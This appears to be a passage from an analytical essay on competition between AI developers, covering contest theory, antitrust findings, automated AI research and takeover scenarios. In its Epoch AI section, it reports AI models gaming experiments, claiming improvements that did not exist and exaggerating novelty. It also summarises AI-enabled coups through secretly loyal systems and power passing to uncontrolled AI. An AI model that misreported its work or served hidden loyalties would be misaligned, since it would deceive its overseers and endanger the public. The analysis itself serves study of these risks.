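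American companies have adopted Chinese open models for the same reason. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a congressional report that cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. These companies can modify the models and run them without depending on the original developer. The report recommends banning the models from federal contract work, which would reduce competition for that work.

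Prices for a given level of quality fall by about 70 percent a year on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens almost entirely because new models offer more for the money, while the prices of existing models stay about the same. A developer that releases nothing new therefore loses customers even if no rival cuts the price of an existing model. Falling prices help only those entrants that can keep paying to develop new models.

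### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have worried more about partnerships and distribution than about any single developer's market share. In April 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that the companies could use their control of chips, data or access to customers to protect their positions.

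The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that these deals gave the cloud companies rights to revenue and influence, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could limit rivals' access to compute. They didn't conclude that the partnerships broke the law.

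The British authority also examined these three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. Those decisions depended on whether the investors had gained enough influence or met other legal tests, so they don't establish that the partnerships don't harm competition.

Courts and regulators have intervened more directly over distribution. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini app, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Both measures limit how far a company can use an older monopoly to win the market for assistants, but neither prevents it from winning by building a better assistant.

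### What the losses reveal

OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis. Anthropic lost $0.6 billion that quarter, after a profit of $1.0 billion in the second. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of $1.4 billion.

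One might expect rivals to lose money simultaneously when together they spend most of a prize competing for it. Their spending can be that high because m is high or because there are many of them. Ten equal rivals would spend 90 percent of the prize at m = 1, while two would need m = 1.8 to spend the same share.

The theory also doesn't predict that companies will lose money on average. A quarterly loss may instead reflect overspending, as in laboratory experiments, or investment in future sales. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and a company that expects even a fraction of that growth has good reason to spend more than it earns today, whatever the value of m.

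Anthropic's accounts show how hard it is to infer decisiveness from spending. In the ratio form, a developer in an interior equilibrium spends a fraction m(1 − p) of its winnings on competing, where m measures decisiveness and p is the developer's market share. If the prize is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, Anthropic won $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 70 percent of that on computing for research. This implies an m of 1.4 if Anthropic held half the market and 0.9 if it held a quarter. If the research was aimed at a future market three times as large, m would instead be 0.5 or 0.3.

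## Could automated research turn a lead into lasting power?

AI developers have so far overtaken one another every few months, partly because followers can hire the leader's staff and copy its methods. That could change if AI systems did the research themselves. The developer with the best model would also have the best researchers, could run as many copies of them as its chips allowed, and could use them to build an even better model. A lead of a few months might then grow until no rival could catch up.

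The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called the result a decisive strategic advantage. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position strong enough for complete world domination. That is a far stronger condition than high decisiveness in contest theory. Decisiveness measures how much effort affects the chance of winning one contest, while a decisive strategic advantage would let the winner prevent any further contest.

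Bostrom thought much depended on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts weeks and the closest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it together. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slower takeoff could still give the leader a decisive advantage, because a one-year lead is a larger technological gap when technology changes faster.

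### The condition for accelerating progress

Better AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Let S be the level of a developer's software, meaning how much its AI can do with a given amount of compute, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into it. Suppose that

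S = E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each doubling of total effort, E, produces r doublings of software, S. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as the developer can hire. Once AI does it, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because better software provides more or better AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of S is then proportional to E^(r − 1), so progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r equals 1 and slows if r is below 1. At r = 2, each doubling of software takes 71 percent as long as the one before, while at r = 0.5 it takes twice as long.

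Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates such a loop with compute held fixed. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns by comparing the speed of software progress with growth in the number of researchers behind it. They found that software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which would put r above 1. But the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort because it misses differences in ability and ideas borrowed from other fields.

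To see how r affects a contest, suppose A's software starts 20 percent better than B's. A and B have equal compute, learn nothing from each other, and have both automated their research. B's software initially takes six months to double.

| Returns to research (r) | A's lead at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
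| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 12.6 to 1 |

The r = 1 threshold resembles the one for reinvested revenue, but automated research can make a lead grow even if neither developer wins any customers.

Measured in time, though, A's lead doesn't grow. Both developers follow the same path, and B stays between one and two months behind in every row. At r = 2, a two-month lead gives A a far larger software advantage at the end than at the beginning. The formula would make A's software infinitely good before month 19, so some physical limit must stop it earlier, and B would reach the same limit soon after A. A's advantage would be enormous but brief unless A used it to stop B from catching up.

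Automated research can thus make an early lead more decisive without changing m in any single contest. This example assumes that m is 0.34, the estimate from test questions in the section on computing power, and that better software is equivalent to more compute. At r = 2, A wins 52 percent of comparisons at the start and 70 percent after 18 months. Over those 18 months, the exponent that links A's initial lead to its odds of winning rises from 0.34 to about 4.7.

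### Why experiments could slow the loop

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research effort in the earlier example followed this formula and compute stayed fixed, better software would raise only the labour term, so r would have to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

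Compute may matter even more than that. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives compute about two-thirds of the weight, leaving labour about one-third. Effective returns then fall to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts them below 1. To bring them above 1, r would have to exceed about 3.

Eth and Davidson reply in their online summary that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, the threshold would return to 1. Compute needs may not fall that fast if methods that work in small models fail in large ones, because researchers would have to keep testing them at full scale. Both formulas also assume that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. If every idea needs some minimum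 amount of compute, extra AI researchers will eventually sit idle until more chips are available.

In practice, developers don't hold compute fixed. If A has 1.5 times B's research compute and equal labour, A progresses 20 percent faster under Greenblatt's formula. If B's software improves fourfold in a year, this difference alone gives A a software lead of about 1.3 to 1. The need for experiments may therefore slow the feedback loop while making the contest for chips more important.

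### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

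METR relied partly on an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capability index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) report how much the result depends on the method.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
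| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that other factors, such as hiring, probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

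Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that Anthropic's researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that training compute contributes part of all progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for algorithms, labour must have risen four to nine times, the square of that speed-up. After allowing for harder problems, Cotra estimates that it rose about 10 times. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

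Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software progress takes a 3.5-fold increase in labour if compute is fixed, but only a doubling of both if compute can grow too. In Tadepalli's analysis, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once research compute is allowed to grow. A rival would then need chips as well as good AI researchers to keep up, and a regulator could slow the process by limiting compute for research.

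Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy allows this because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. Anthropic didn't say in the filing how much acceleration it expects, or when.

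A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. If AI gave researchers a large one-time boost and returns were low, progress would jump and then slow again. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it would need several more generations of models to measure whether each one speeds up the next.

### Can AI do research by itself?

The models of a feedback loop assume that AI does the research, whereas METR mainly studied AI helping people. Epoch AI tested the more demanding assumption. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two AI models each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a training method, which was compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

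After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance, although it reported an improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. People would therefore have to check the work carefully, which limits how much time automated research saves.

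*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports similar difficulties. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness because they test narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

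These failures are compatible with METR's finding. A company can progress faster if AI writes code and runs more experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. But human judgement then limits the pace of research, and hiring good researchers still helps a follower catch up. Experts disagree about how long that will last. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software.

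Better models might also widen the gap between developers before research is fully automated. The AI company Prime Intellect asked several models to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, but a developer whose AI wastes fewer experiments makes more research progress with the same chips.

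### Why faster progress need not widen the gaps

Suppose capability grows each year by the equivalent of a 16-fold increase in compute, and developer B is six months behind developer A. A's lead is then 4 to 1. If both developers double their pace on the same day, the lead stays at 4 to 1, but B's delay shrinks to three months because B now covers the same distance in half the time.

Suppose instead that each developer speeds up only when its AI reaches a certain level. A reaches that level six months earlier and extends its lead until B gets there too. By then the lead has grown to 16 to 1, and it stays there, with B again six months behind. At m = 0.34, A's chance of winning a comparison rises from 62 to 72 percent. The lead would grow further only if there were another acceleration and A reached it first.

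Several developers are already using AI in this way. OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. METR's estimate was lower when it included other developers, which could mean that they accelerated less than Anthropic, or that Anthropic was partly catching up after a slow period. If Anthropic was catching up, its faster progress would have narrowed an existing gap between developers before opening a new one.

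Followers can also use the leader's products for research. If A sells its best model, B can buy it, so A keeps the full benefit only if it withholds the model and gives up the revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that companies already have stronger models than those they sell, and that Anthropic's acceleration is much harder to see when those stronger models are left out. A company's internal lead could therefore be larger than the gaps of several months between public models.

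A developer's research secrets can leak even if its models don't. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the company thinks rivals could use its methods. Anthropic's prospectus also presents automated research as necessary to its business. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it "closes the loop". But companies list many risks in a prospectus, and several developers could lose to rivals in this way at once.

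### Turning a lead into wealth or military power

A developer with much better AI would still need a way to turn it into power over others, and economic growth is one possibility. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in artificial general intelligence brings temporary gains and when it becomes self-reinforcing.

A lasting difference in growth rates makes a country dominant even if it never defeats anyone, while a temporary lead produces only a modest lasting gain. Suppose a country with 25 percent of world income uses AI to grow by 20 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. If the others adopt the same technology after two years, the leader's share settles at 31 percent. If they never do, it passes 50 percent after about seven years.

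Sytsma's model has only two blocs, so it leaves out alliances and third countries. A related essay, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that the results concern gaps in income, not military power, and are not calibrated forecasts. It also warns that economic competition may stay unequal even if AI capabilities converge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that organisations adopt new technology slowly because they must change their procedures and satisfy safety rules. This delay would give rivals time to catch up. Selling AI abroad would also spread its benefits, though the developer could keep much of the profit.

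Military force could work faster. For *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders about how AI might affect deterrence, the use of force and the resources behind national power. An AI system that found enemy submarines or disabled command networks could make a rival's existing weapons useless.

Nuclear weapons make this much harder than winning most battles, because the leader must destroy nearly all of them. If a rival has ten missile submarines and the leader has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. A government that expected to lose its deterrent could also act early. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival dominate.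 The threat of sabotage may restrain a leader, but only if rivals can detect the project in time and can disrupt it.

A company alone would have trouble using either form of military power, because it has no army and depends on a state for electricity, property rights and permission to operate. Its lead in military technology would more likely give power to a government that controlled the company, or to the company if it had gained control of its government.

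### Influencing a government or seizing it

A developer might gain political power by becoming hard to replace. If ministries and armed forces depended on one company's AI, its executives could bargain over laws, contracts or the use of force. They would also know more than the officials who regulate them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that this gap in knowledge already leaves governments poorly prepared for sudden advances. It suggests that companies with superintelligent AI could conduct cyberattacks, influence politics or even build weapons to seize power.

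Competition limits this influence as long as other companies offer similar models. A government that can change suppliers has less reason to give in, and rival developers have reason to lobby against special favours. The danger grows if a capability gap lasts longer than a government needs to replace its supplier. Changing the AI in a weapons system could take years, though, so even a lead of months might give a company some influence there.

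Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more extreme possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes a state today needs help from soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse. Replacing these people with AI systems would remove that protection if the systems obeyed one person or had secret loyalties built into them. Either a head of government or a company executive could use such systems to seize power. In this account, the plotters need exclusive access to AI good enough to replace key people, but not necessarily a lead over every other country.

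Sceptics reply that AI gains this kind of power only if institutions give it authority over weapons, communications or administration. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit that power. Defenders could also use AI to look for hidden loyalties or resist cyberattacks. But those protections would be weaker if automation moved quickly and only one group had the best models.

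A developer's leaders might also fail to control the systems that gave them their lead. According to Zinner, Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. Power could then pass to a smaller group of insiders who still understand those processes, or to AI systems that no one controls. In response, the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to watch for threats from people and AI systems.

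### Governments as contestants

A government can prevail over a company without building better models. It can ban exports, cancel contracts, seize property and decide who may buy chips. In the ratio form, such actions change a developer's multiplier, which is how much it gets from each unit of effort. If A outspends B four to one at m = 1, it wins 80 percent of the time. If the government cuts A's multiplier to a quarter of B's, A wins half the time. At m = 5, A would still win more than 99 percent of the time with that reduced multiplier. A ban sets the multiplier to zero, so A has no chance of winning in either case.

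The American government used this power on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI released its new model only to "trusted partners" (Buntz, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, 2026). Lawfare says the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

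The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's best model was less than a month behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index that June. When leads are this short, a brief intervention can affect which company is ahead with customers. But a ban on selling a model would not necessarily stop a company from using it for research. If the research loop matters more than sales, a government would have to inspect or restrict what happens inside the company, and METR's experience suggests that outsiders learn late about what happens there.

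The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of the company's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. CFR describes this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal appeals court let the designation stand, although in August a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic got some protection from an independent court, but none from having one of the best models.

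These cases involved a company whose lead was small. A government might treat a company with a much larger lead differently, because weakening it could help a foreign rival. The government might offer that company money, chips and protection from competition in return for control, which would strengthen both at the expense of everyone else. A foreign government could respond by supporting its own developer or attacking the leader's data centres.

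The race models discussed earlier leave out most of this because their contestants choose only how much to spend or how fast to develop, under rules that none of them can change. A model that includes only companies can therefore predict a lasting monopoly that a government would break up, or a competitive industry that a government would take over. Five equal developers would count as a dispersed industry in such a model, even if one government decided what all five could build and who could use it.
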